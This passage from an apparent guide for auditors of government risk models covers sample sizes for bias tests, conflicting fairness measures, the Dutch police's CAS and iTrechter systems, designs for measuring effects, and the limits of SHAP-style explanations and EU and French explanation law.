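n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates she wants to tell apart. The 1.96 belongs to a significance level of 5%, which means that she will wrongly report a difference in 5% of cases where none exists. The 0.84 belongs to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it does exist. For selection rates of 10% and 12%:

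n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

She therefore needs about 3,800 people in each group. If the minority makes up 5% of recipients, a simple random sample would need about 76,000 people to include that many of them, so drawing the same number from each group requires a much smaller sample. Larger gaps are easier to detect, and telling 10% from 20% takes only about 200 people per group.

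Samples of this size are manageable for selection rates because the auditor only has to look people up in a file. Comparing how often two groups actually misuse a grant requires random investigations. To distinguish a misuse rate of 10% in one group from 12% in the other, DUO would have needed about 7,600 random home visits, but the 2014 data contain only 2,810 visits.

An agency may present the lack of a significant difference in a small test as proof of equal treatment. With 1,000 people per group, an auditor would miss a real difference between rates of 10% and 12% about 70% of the time. She should therefore report the range of differences consistent with her data. In very large files, a difference too small to matter may still be statistically significant.

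### Why error rates cannot all be equal

Even with perfect data, a model usually cannot perform equally on every measure across groups. Suppose it has a hit rate of 50% and a miss rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and that 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second have an error in their payment. The model finds 60% of the errors, which is 120 in the first group and 60 in the second. Because its hit rate is 50%, it also flags one person without an error for every error it finds. So 120 of the 800 people without an error in the first group (15%) get a needless check, compared with 60 of the 900 in the second (6.7%).

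The general formula, in which the base rate is the share of people in the group who have the problem, is:

false-alarm rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − hit rate) / hit rate] × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same hit rate and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ. The only exceptions are a model that never raises a false alarm and one that finds no errors.

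This conflict was central to the dispute about COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending. Verma and colleagues cite the audit by the newsroom ProPublica as having revealed racial bias. ProPublica found that false-alarm rates were higher for Black defendants. The supplier replied that hit rates were roughly the same for Black and white defendants, which can be true even when false-alarm rates differ.

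An agency could bring the false-alarm rates closer together by using a different threshold for each group. But that would treat people differently because of their origin, which is direct discrimination unless the law makes an exception. The agency could also choose a model with smaller differences, or check fewer people. An auditor cannot demand equality on all measures, so she should decide beforehand which one matters most for the decision being audited. For home visits there is a good case for the false-alarm rate, since equal hit rates do not help an innocent student who is visited. She should also ask where the base rates come from, because past enforcement can distort them.

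### Which differences may be adjusted away

Agencies often respond to a gap between groups by saying the groups differ in other ways. In the invented city, the model selected 14% of group A and 8% of group B overall, but it selected 20% of each group in the north and 5% of each in the south. The gap disappears if the auditor adjusts for district by comparing only people in the same district.

This would happen with any model that applies the same rule to everyone. People who are identical on all its variables get the same score, so adjusting for all those variables always reduces the gap to zero. By this reasoning, DUO's profile treated every student equally, and the Spanish pension rules treated part-time men and women alike.

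Whether an adjustment is fair depends on why the groups differ. Recipients in the north may more often have irregular wages, which lead to payment errors. Or landlords in the south may have turned away people from group A, and officials may have assumed without evidence that the north was riskier. The selection figures would be the same in both cases, so they cannot show which explanation is correct. In the second case, adjusting for district would make group A's higher selection rate look justified, even though it resulted from housing discrimination and the officials' assumption.

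There are good reasons to adjust for some factors. If irregular wages cause errors and are more common in one group, a useful model will select more people from that group. Calling the whole gap discrimination would then attribute a difference in the labour market to the model. In answers about OxRec published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), state secretary Van Bruggen agreed that statistical differences between groups are not automatically discrimination. She also said that taking them into account can be justified but must be substantiated, and that ignoring relevant factors may make a risk estimate less realistic.

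An agency allowed to choose which variables to adjust for can keep adding them until the gap between groups disappears, even though each variable may be part of how one group is disadvantaged.

The legal test for indirect discrimination starts with the disadvantage people actually experience, so the auditor first reports the unadjusted gap. The agency can then use adjusted figures to argue that the gap is justified. It should have to show, preferably with random checks, that each factor it adjusts for is linked to the problem, and explain why that factor may lawfully count against people. The auditor can publish the gap before and after each adjustment, so that readers who reject an adjustment can see what difference it makes. Legislators and judges ultimately decide which adjustments are acceptable.

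### OxRec's neighbourhood and income variables

The Dutch version of OxRec, a model still under review, leaves out migration background but includes a neighbourhood score and income level. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The responsible minister replied that the score selected people by socio-economic status, not by ethnicity. This did not answer the warning, because indirect discrimination always works through a criterion that is officially about something else.

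The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classifies both variables as likely proxies for race or nationality. It sets strict conditions for using them, including that they substantially improve the model, that there is no reasonable alternative, and that the benefits outweigh the harm to individuals and society. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* concluded that the probation service had not met these conditions and had not even compared OxRec's quality with and without the two variables.

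The service had argued that the neighbourhood score changes the predicted chance by only 0–2% on average. That suggests any disadvantage from this variable is small, but it also makes it hard to claim that the variable improves the predictions much. Nobody has reported the effect of leaving out income.

The inspectorate's case has a gap too, because it inferred from the institute's list that the variables probably disadvantage people with a migration background but did not measure whether they do. Statistics Netherlands could link the logged OxRec cases to data on people's origin, as it did for DUO's students. An auditor could then refit the formula without the two variables and compare the accuracy and the share of each group rated high risk. If accuracy hardly changes, the service has no good argument for keeping the variables. If accuracy clearly falls, the service still has to show that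 the accuracy gained by keeping them justifies the disadvantage. Van Bruggen has said that the service is investigating possible discriminatory elements and will remove variables only if they lead to an unjustified distinction.

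## Judging whether the predictions improve results

An auditor can judge the remaining claim, that using a model improves results, only against what would have happened without it. If an agency uses the model to find existing errors, the auditor has to ask whom it would have checked otherwise. If a school or police force uses the model to prevent something, the auditor also has to find out whether intervening changes the outcome.

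### What staff would have found anyway

In the invented benefits agency, the model's 2,000 checks find 300 errors (15%), 200 more than random checks would. But an agency without a model would probably let its staff choose which files to check. Suppose experienced staff would find errors in 13% of the files they picked, or 260. The model then adds only 40. If each error is worth €1,500 to the agency and the model costs €100,000 a year, the model brings in €300,000 more than random checks would, well above its cost, but only €60,000 more than the staff would, so it loses money compared with them.

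To measure the staff's hit rate, the agency can have the staff and the model each select files from the same population, without telling investigators who selected each file, as Rotterdam did in its trial. With 1,000 files from each, the margin around the difference in hit rates is about three percentage points. That is enough to confirm a ten-point advantage, but confirming a two-point advantage would take about 4,700 files from each.

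Comparisons with human judgment sometimes favour the model by a wide margin. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City arrest records to simulate bail decisions and estimated that a model could reduce missed court dates by up to about 25% without sending more people to jail. But the simulation assumed that the model's ranking would decide who went to jail, and real judges can ignore a score. Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Because staff may not follow a model, an auditor should measure the results they achieve with it.

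### High risk and high benefit

When an agency uses a risk score to decide who gets help, the people at highest risk are not always those who would benefit most. Suppose a programme lowers the risk of eviction from 40% to 38% in one group and from 20% to 10% in another. A hundred places would prevent 2 evictions in the first group and 10 in the second. An agency that allocated the places by risk would give them all to the first group and prevent eight fewer evictions than if it had given them to the second, even if its model ranked everyone's risk perfectly.

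What matters for prevention is this difference:

effect of a place = risk without the programme − risk with the programme

At best, a risk model estimates only the risk without the programme. If its training data include people who received help, it may underestimate that risk for similar people. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had been treating the patients with asthma more intensively because they were in greater danger.

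Selecting by risk can still be right. If the programme cut everyone's risk by a quarter, from 40% to 30% in the high-risk group and from 20% to 15% in the other, the high-risk group would benefit twice as much. An agency may also want to help the people in most danger even if fewer of them benefit. That is a legitimate political choice, but whoever makes it should know that it leads to eight more evictions in the first example. The auditor can ask what evidence the agency has on how the effect varies with risk.

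The Dutch police already knew of this distinction. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2016) described a stage after crime prediction, called "prescriptive policing", in which a system would predict how effective a particular deployment of officers would be.

### Designs for measuring the effect

An auditor can look for three kinds of comparison in existing records, or ask the agency to set one up.

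| Design | What the auditor compares | Assumption | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | People, offices or days that a lottery assigned to the model or to the usual method | Only the lottery decides, and one group's treatment does not affect the other | Staff bypass the lottery, or both groups end up with much the same treatment |
| Threshold comparison | People who scored just above and just below the threshold | Nothing else changes at the threshold, and staff cannot push people across it | Staff adjust answers to get someone selected, and the result says little about people far from the threshold |
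| Staggered introduction | The change in offices that already use the model and in those that do not yet | Without the model, both would have changed by the same amount | The offices with the worst recent figures start first, or the problem moves to a neighbouring area |

An auditor can learn whether a programme works if its places are assigned by lottery. She can learn whether the model selects people better than staff do if the offices that use it are chosen by lottery. A lottery for places that includes people at every level of risk can show her both, because she can calculate afterwards how many cases each way of selecting would have prevented. When 300 people qualify for 100 places, 200 go without even if there is no lottery, though agencies often object that a lottery withholds help from people who need it.

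Researchers have tested police forecasts in randomized trials. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), George Mohler and colleagues had a program and crime analysts each choose areas to patrol in Los Angeles, then randomly selected which choices officers received each day. Patrols based on the program's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while those based on the analysts' choices had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had a stake in PredPol, the company that sold the method, so independent results carry more weight. In *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), Priscillia Hunt and colleagues found no statistically significant reduction in property crime, though the trial was small and some police districts did not carry out the plan as intended.

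For a threshold comparison, suppose a school system offers coaching to every pupil with a score of at least 0.60. If 30% of pupils just above the threshold drop out and 34% of those just below it do, coaching may have reduced dropout by about four percentage points. The auditor should also count the pupils at each score. An unusually large number at 0.60 or 0.61 suggests that teachers changed answers to get certain pupils into the programme, and those pupils may differ from the ones just below the threshold.

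When a model is introduced in stages, auditors can estimate its effect by comparing the change in districts that have started using it with the change in districts that are still waiting. If burglaries fall from 200 to 150 in the first group and from 200 to 160 in the second, the model may have prevented 10 burglaries, not the 50 that a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. Choosing the starting order at random makes it more credible that the two groups would otherwise have had the same trend.

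An evaluation without random assignment has to construct its comparison group. *Evaluating place-based policing in Amsterdam* compared areas that received extra police attention with artificial control areas built from similar neighbourhoods. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Crime-related calls to the police fell by about 23% relative to the control areas. The study tested a way of policing, not an algorithm, but it shows that researchers can measure the effects of preventive police work in a Dutch city.

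### CAS, the crime forecast without a measure of success

For about ten years the Dutch police used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to forecast where and when crimes would occur. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* explains that the system divided a police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted recent incidents of a certain type in or around the square and known suspects living nearby, over a 12-week period. Logistic regression turned these counts into the chance of another incident, and a map showed the squares and times with a higher risk. Staff combined the map with other information to advise where officers should go.

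In questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2015), members of parliament asked whether CAS had helped to reduce burglaries in Amsterdam, and what evidence showed this. The police introduced it nationally in 2017 anyway and stopped using it in December 2025. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Politie gestopt met algoritme dat criminaliteit voorspelde*, a news agency report, the police concluded that the operational value of CAS was unclear because the system had no clear goals or measurable success criteria.

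The justice minister gave a slightly different account in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026). He wrote that CAS had made a positive contribution in several police teams, although its exact added value was unclear, and that the criteria formulated for CAS no longer met current standards. An auditor would ask for any such criteria and for the results. If there were no criteria, it is hard to see what the claim of a positive contribution rests on apart from the teams' impressions.

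He also pointed out that the results of prevention are hard to measure. This makes the hit rate of a crime forecast hard to interpret. Suppose burglars would strike in 30 of 1,000 marked squares, and patrols deter them in 10 of those squares. The hit rate falls from 3% to 2% because the patrols worked, whereas ineffective patrols would have left it at 3%.

The police could have solved this by leaving a random sample of the high-risk squares off the map. If burglaries occurred in 3% of the hidden squares and 2% of the visible ones, the map and the patrols together prevented burglaries in 1% of the visible squares. Detecting a difference of this size takes about 3,800 squares in each group, or more if the same squares are flagged repeatedly. Officers could still have responded to emergency calls in the hidden squares. To learn whether the forecast itself added anything, the police could have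 compared it with a simple map of last month's burglaries.

A low hit rate doesn't always mean that patrols prevented the predicted crimes. The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) compared crime reports in Plainfield, New Jersey, with 23,760 predictions from Geolitica, formerly PredPol. Route Fifty's republished version (2023) gives success rates of 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. Officers reported visiting only 129 of the predicted locations, about one in 184, so patrols can hardly explain why so few predictions matched a reported crime. Some of the predicted crimes may have happened but gone unreported. The case also can't show whether patrols based on the software would reduce crime, because Plainfield barely tried them.

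The police have archived the data, code and documentation of CAS and will destroy them after five years. Until about the end of 2030, an auditor could still compare the old CAS forecasts with a simple map, even if she can no longer measure the effect of the patrols.

### Other police systems with the same gap

Debrauwer and Davidson (2026) titled their August article *Politie-algoritme 'voorspelde' jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte* ("Police algorithm 'predicted' crime for years. Without proof that it worked"). That description would fit several systems, including RTI-G, another tool the Dutch police used, from 2015, to predict which individuals would become violent. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour* cites Marc Schuilenburg, a professor of digital surveillance, who saw the underlying documents and noted that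 the police had not evaluated RTI-G's effectiveness.

Police on the Belgian coast began using prediction software in 2016. Eticas Foundation's *Predictive Policing in Belgium* reports that the chief commissioner linked it to a 40% drop in crime. This figure compares crime before and after the software was introduced, so an auditor would first want to know how much crime fell in places without it. Belgian and Dutch forces may also have exchanged evidence about these systems. An opinion by the Belgian commission on access to government documents, CTB (2026), concerns a request for their correspondence about CAS, the end of its use, and the effectiveness of predictive systems in general.

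The Dutch city of Heerlen still has time to plan an evaluation. Security.NL's *Gemeente Heerlen wil met AI criminaliteit in de stad gaan voorspellen* describes the city's project to predict crime and disorder, which has a €5 million EU subsidy. The city expects a first version at the end of 2026 and wants to experiment with it in a closed group until spring 2028. It could decide now what would count as success, and draw lots for which neighbourhoods start first.

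### iTrechter, where the controls worked and the benefit is unknown

The Dutch police's iTrechter ("i-funnel") searches data from sensors, such as cameras that read number plates, for patterns that may point to crime. Each pattern is a "profile", and a vehicle that matches one produces a "hit". The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid* (May 2026) examined how a flexible intervention team uses it on motorways. Officers decide from experience which hits to follow up, and they may use their powers only if they also see other suspicious behaviour.

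The auditors checked 48 risks with the Court's own framework and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. The police have to justify each profile, a public prosecutor must approve it, and it may run for at most a year. The team often discusses its profiles with the people who build them, so mistakes are corrected quickly. But the police had not carried out the mandatory data protection assessment, and they had been planning for five years to replace the outdated software.

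But nobody recorded what the hits on this team's profiles led to, so the auditors could not establish how many hits officers had followed up or how many of those had produced a result. They noted that the police did not generally work with iTrechter this way.

Good controls can leave this gap because most of them cover the steps before a hit or the computers that produce it. A prosecutor can approve a profile, and IT staff can manage access and make backups, without anyone knowing whether any stop uncovered a crime.

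The team adjusts its profiles based on experience, but experience is a poor substitute for records. Officers probably remember a car full of drugs better than thirty cars in which they found nothing, and they never learn what was in the cars they let pass. Suppose iTrechter produces 1,000 hits, officers follow up 200, and 20 of those lead to a result, a success rate of 10%. If the same officers find something in 9% of the cars they stop without a hit, iTrechter adds two results per 200 stops while requiring cameras to scan every passing vehicle.

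To find out whether the predictions improve results, the police would have to log every hit, whether officers followed it up and what they found, and keep the same records for stops made without a hit. They could also switch the system off during randomly chosen shifts and compare the results per hour of work. When a profile reaches the one-year limit, a prosecutor could ask for these figures before approving a similar one.

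The police could object, with some justification, that few other police methods have to meet this standard. The Netherlands Court of Audit's 2026 report on criminal investigations, for example, is titled *Little insight into effectiveness of over euro 3 billion of police spending*. But a computer system can record its own hits automatically, which makes it easier to evaluate than most police work.

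### The case against predictive optimization

Some researchers think governments should meet a heavy burden of proof before they use such models at all. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, is the best-known statement of this view. The paper defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and making decisions about those people based on the predictions. Developers justify such systems mainly by their accuracy, but Wang and colleagues argue that accuracy is not enough to justify them.

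They list seven recurring problems. Auditors can test for five of them with the methods described so far: labels that differ from what the agency cares about, differences between training data and live use, outcomes that nobody can predict well, unequal performance across groups, and gaming. The other two are that people often cannot contest the decisions, and that even good predictions may not lead to good decisions, as in the eviction example. They found these problems in eight real systems used for consequential decisions, and concluded that developers should have to show why the problems do not undermine a particular system.

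How an auditor treats missing evidence depends on who bears the burden of proof. CAS ran for a decade while its benefit remained unclear. If the police must prove that the system works, the lack of evidence is itself a reason to stop using it. Otherwise, the system can continue until critics prove that it does not work, which is nearly impossible when nobody records the results.

Human decisions have many of the same problems. Caseworkers can be inconsistent and biased, and their hunches are no easier to contest than a score. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (2024), Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan estimated the social returns of algorithms in areas such as criminal justice, medicine and regulation. They found that each algorithm they examined produced large benefits and more than paid for itself. These estimates depend on how closely officials follow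 the algorithm, so Kentucky's experience is a reason to treat them with caution.

A study of workplace inspections offers more direct evidence that predicting risk can be enough. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), by Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel, could measure the effect of inspections because OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, had allocated some of them at random. Inspections reduced serious injuries by an average of 9% over five years. The agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would have the largest effect. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

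This answers the claim that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, at least for this agency, but only because the agency had used a lottery. The defenders' best example rests on the kind of evidence that Wang and colleagues want developers to provide. Their argument applies only to predictions about individuals' future behavior, so it doesn't cover CAS, which predicted crime in areas, or a model that looks for existing payment errors. For a payment-error model, a comparison with random checks and staff may be sufficient proof.

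### Wisconsin's early-warning system

Wisconsin's public schools use a model to predict which pupils are at risk of not graduating, so that they can get help early. Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe evaluated it with almost ten years of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2025). The model ranked pupils accurately by risk. To measure its effect on graduation, the researchers compared pupils on either side of the thresholds between risk categories. Placing pupils in a higher risk category may have raised their graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers could not reliably rule out that it had no effect.

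An auditor who had tested only the predictions would have judged the system favorably. The inconclusive result does not show that the help was useless. Comparing pupils near the threshold provides little evidence about those at the highest risk, and a category can affect pupils only if their school treats them differently because of it.

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could target help just as efficiently without individual scores, using only information about schools and districts, because dropout in Wisconsin depends so heavily on where pupils go to school. In an invented example, 40% of pupils drop out at one school and 4% at another. If the state had money to help 100 pupils, choosing them at random from the first school would reach about 40 who would otherwise drop out. A model would have to do much better than that to justify collecting data on every child in the state.

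Shirali, Abebe and Hardt reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (2024). Allocating help by individual predictions did better than allocating it by the average for each school, hospital or neighbourhood only when those units differed little and the budget was large. Besides comparing a government model with random checks and experienced staff, an auditor can therefore also compare it with giving help to everyone, or to a random selection of people, in the places with the worst figures.

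### Whom to help, and whether to buy a better model

Recent studies have tested selection by risk against selection by expected benefit. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2025), Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess analysed an experiment that randomly assigned more than 53,000 American students to either receive or not receive reminders to renew their financial aid. In one year, reminding everyone raised early renewal by 6.4 percentage points from 37%. Concentrating on the students least likely to renew, as a typical risk model would, was a bad choice. Students with a middling chance of renewing responded best, perhaps because they needed only a small push.

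The same pattern can appear when the aim is to help the poor. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025), by Johannes Haushofer and colleagues, used data from a cash transfer programme in Kenya and found that selecting households only by how poor they were was generally unattractive, even for a policymaker who cared much more about the poorest than about others.

Requiring every agency to predict benefit instead of risk would be premature. Vibhhu Sharma and Bryan Wilder compared the two in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2025), using data from five randomised trials. Selecting people by benefit did much better when the benefit could be estimated accurately, but most of the trials had too little information for that. An agency with a small trial may be able to tell whether a programme works on average, and perhaps for two or three broad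 groups, but not for each person.

Even where risk is the right criterion, improving the model may not be the best use of money. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), Unai Fischer-Abaigar, Christoph Kern and Perdomo used a mathematical model and German data on long-term unemployment to compare the value of better predictions with that of more capacity to help people. Better predictions tended to be most valuable when the existing ones were either almost useless or already nearly perfect. In between, adding capacity often did more.

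An auditor can make this comparison for an agency that wants to replace its model. Suppose an employment service has 1,000 coaching places for 10,000 newly unemployed people, and under its current model 300 of the places go to people who would otherwise still be unemployed after a year. A more accurate model would raise that number to 340. Keeping the current model and adding 200 places would raise it to 350. If the new model costs €400,000 a year and a place costs €1,000, the extra places would cost €200,000, half as much as the new model, and reach 10 more of these people.

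## Weighing explanations of individual scores as evidence

Most tests of a risk model cover many cases together, but a recipient facing a check wants to know why the model gave her a high score. Software can list reasons for every score, and an agency may show an auditor these lists as proof that its model is transparent. The lists are evidence of how the model arrives at a score, but weak evidence that the score is right or that anyone will notice when it is wrong.

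### What attributions and counterfactuals compute

An attribution divides a model's score among the variables. The usual method relies on Shapley values, which come from game theory. It compares the model's expected output with and without knowledge of one variable, repeats this for every combination of the other variables, and averages the differences. The best-known software for this is SHAP. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026), for example, uses SHAP to show why a model rates a particular job advertisement as a likely case of labour exploitation.

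For a linear model with independent variables, the difference is the same for every combination, because learning someone's value always replaces the average with that value. The result is:

contribution = weight × (person's value − average value)

Suppose an agency calculates the log-odds of a payment error as −3.5 + 0.7 × (moved house) + 0.4 × (number of late forms). A fifth of recipients moved in the past year, and the average number of late forms is 0.5. A recipient who moved and sent in three forms late has log-odds of −1.6, or about a 17% chance of a payment error. The average values give log-odds of −3.16. Relative to the average, the move adds 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the late forms add 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0, which make up the difference of 1.56.

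A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have altered the decision. If the agency checks everyone who scores above 15%, this recipient would have avoided a check if she had two late forms instead of three (a score of 12%) or if she had not moved (9%). Which change counts as smaller depends on how the software's developers chose to compare a late form with a house move.

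Both kinds of explanation describe the model, but they don't show what would have happened to the recipient if she had acted differently. If moves and payment errors both tend to follow a separation, staying in her old home would have lowered her score but left her payment just as likely to be wrong.

### One score, several explanations

The reasons also depend on choices that do not affect the score. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for a variable treated as unknown. If the reference is a person who did not move and had no late forms, instead of the average recipient, the contributions above become 0.7 and 1.2.

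The way developers record a variable can also change the explanation, as the title of *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) indicates. Suppose nobody has more than three late forms, and the developers replace the number with yes-or-no variables for at least one, at least two, and three late forms. If each variable has a weight of 0.4, every score stays the same. But if 30%, 15% and 5% of recipients meet these conditions, the contribution of 1.0 from late forms splits into 0.28, 0.34 and 0.38, and the house move, at 0.56, becomes the main reason listed.

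Variables that always occur together cause a more serious problem. Imagine that an agency's online form exists in only one language. Everyone who needs an interpreter applies on paper, and everyone else applies online. A quarter of recipients are in the first group, and their log-odds of an error are 0.6 higher. Three models fit the past cases equally well:

| Weight for needing an interpreter | Weight for applying on paper | Added to the score of someone with both | Contribution of interpreter | Contribution of paper form |
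| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

These three models are an extreme case of equally accurate models, since each person gets the same score from all three and they select the same people. The past cases can't show which weights are right, because nobody in the files has one characteristic without the other. Yet an auditor who reads "needs an interpreter" will suspect indirect discrimination, while "applied on paper" sounds administrative. To test for discrimination, she should therefore look at whom the model selects, not at the reasons given for the scores. The models would give different scores only if the agency translated its online form. A recipient who needed an interpreter and applied online would then get an extra 0.6, 0 or 0.3, depending on the model.

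One version of Shapley values accounts for such correlations and would give each variable 0.225 under all three models, even a variable with a weight of zero. These values can help an auditor spot proxies, but they would mislead her about which variables the formula uses, so she needs to know which version the agency's software applies.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A caseworker who sees "three late forms" next to a high score may find that sensible and look no further. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible-sounding written explanations without checking closely whether they are accurate or logical. Judges can have a similar problem. Caputo (2026) observes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that when American courts do review the substance of an agency's decision, they often ask whether it is plausible rather than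 correct.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran the experiment that most closely resembles the use of a government risk model. Most of them work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. They had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases from five datasets, one of which contained real financial transactions. Participants saw the model's score, with either no explanation or one of the eight kinds of Shapley explanation, and decided whether the case was a risk. Across 3,735 reviews, no kind of explanation reliably improved accuracy, but three kinds raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. The margins of error for accuracy were wide enough to hide a modest benefit, though Feedzai had an interest in finding one.

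Explanations can also improve average results without helping anyone catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made participants more willing to follow the advice, whether or not it was correct, and this improved their overall accuracy because the advice was usually right. In a benefits agency where 85 out of 100 flags are false alarms, making staff more willing to believe the flags would do harm. An agency that reports better decisions since it introduced explanations should therefore show separately how often staff accept correct scores and how often they reject wrong ones.

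Other recent experiments had similar results, although they mostly tested AI assistance in general. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that some forms of assistance helped people checking facts more than others did when the AI was right but harmed them more when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not change. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance, but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further.

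Some of the evidence is less negative. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who saw explanations pointing to specific passages in the evidence relied on wrong advice no more than people who saw no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which seems to report the same experiment, found that they did not rely on it less either, although they rated these explanations as more helpful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much, was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did their own kind of work. Many of the other studies used paid online participants with no stake in the task. An experienced caseworker with enough time may therefore do better than these experiments suggest, but the result for the fraud analysts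 is a reason not to assume so.

Explanations may not help auditors find shortcuts either. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading signals in data and trained models to rely on them. The explanations they tested were ineffective when the user did not know which signal to look for, and some pointed to a signal that the model did not use. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggested that some methods may work. Even so, an auditor who finds no suspicious reasons in the explanations should test the model on data from other offices and later years.

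### Testing a stated reason

An auditor can guard against being swayed by a plausible explanation by first writing down the reasons she expects. She takes perhaps 50 selected cases, reads each file without the score or the model's reasons, and notes what she thinks would justify a check. The order matters because people can defer to a model once they see its output. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on difficult questions, people who saw a model's answers adopted its wrong ones more often than not. If the explanation includes a reason she didn't expect, such as a paper form, she can ask the agency about it. If it matches her list, she has learned only that the model reflects an assumption she also made, which may be wrong.

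She then tests the stated reason by changing the input. For the recipient with three late forms, she changes the three to zero and leaves the other inputs unchanged. The recipient's chance should fall from 17% to about 6%. If it hardly changes, the explanation does not describe the model. The auditor should also change a few variables that the explanation did not mention. If they affect the result just as much, the explanation has left out important reasons.

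Changing one variable at a time can mislead the auditor when either of two reasons is enough for selection. Suppose a model selects everyone who moved house or has at least three late forms. If someone meets both conditions, changing only one makes no difference, and the auditor could conclude that neither matters. She should therefore also change the main reasons together. With linked variables such as the interpreter and the paper form, she needs to change each one separately to find out which ones the model gives weight to. The test shows what the model computes, but someone still has to investigate why people in that group have more errors.

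The auditor can also test the reviewers. She adds closed files with deliberately wrong scores to a training exercise, shows explanations to half of the reviewers, and counts how many wrong scores each half rejects. To distinguish a rejection rate of 40% from one of 50%, she needs about 385 judgments of wrong scores from each half. She should also check how much work it takes to reject a score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction required extra effort. A caseworker who can accept a score with one click but has to write a memo to reject it faces the same kind of extra effort.

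### What the law requires agencies to explain

In Europe, people affected by some automated decisions have a right to an explanation. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

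A court in Vienna asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what the agency had to disclose under the GDPR, and the answer came in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In France, the Constitutional Council had ruled in 2018 on a law that allows public authorities to take some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The two rulings overlap but set different limits:

| | EU Court of Justice, 2025 | French Constitutional Council, 2018 |
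| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Individual administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm |
| What the person must learn | The procedure and principles actually applied, including which of her personal data the system used | That an algorithm made the decision and, on request, its main characteristics; the authority must be able to explain in detail how it handled her case |
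| If the information is secret | The company or agency gives it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see | The authority may not decide by algorithm alone if secrecy prevents it from explaining how the algorithm works |
| What is ruled out | Handing over only a complex formula; a national law that generally puts trade secrets first | Algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and validation; the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health |

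The CJEU added that a counterfactual explanation could be enough in a case like this one. The recipient with three late forms could learn from a letter that two late forms would not have led to a check. That would help her if one of the forms had arrived on time, but she would not learn from it whether late forms are a good reason to check anyone.

She also couldn't verify the letter. A court-appointed expert in Vienna had wanted her to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of the scores the agency had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The CJEU instead required a concise explanation that an ordinary person can understand. It also required the credit agency to explain why the assessment it sent her differed from the one that led to her being refused the contract. The information the expert wanted disclosed would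 still be useful to an auditor, who can use it to recalculate scores and check whether an agency's letters are true.

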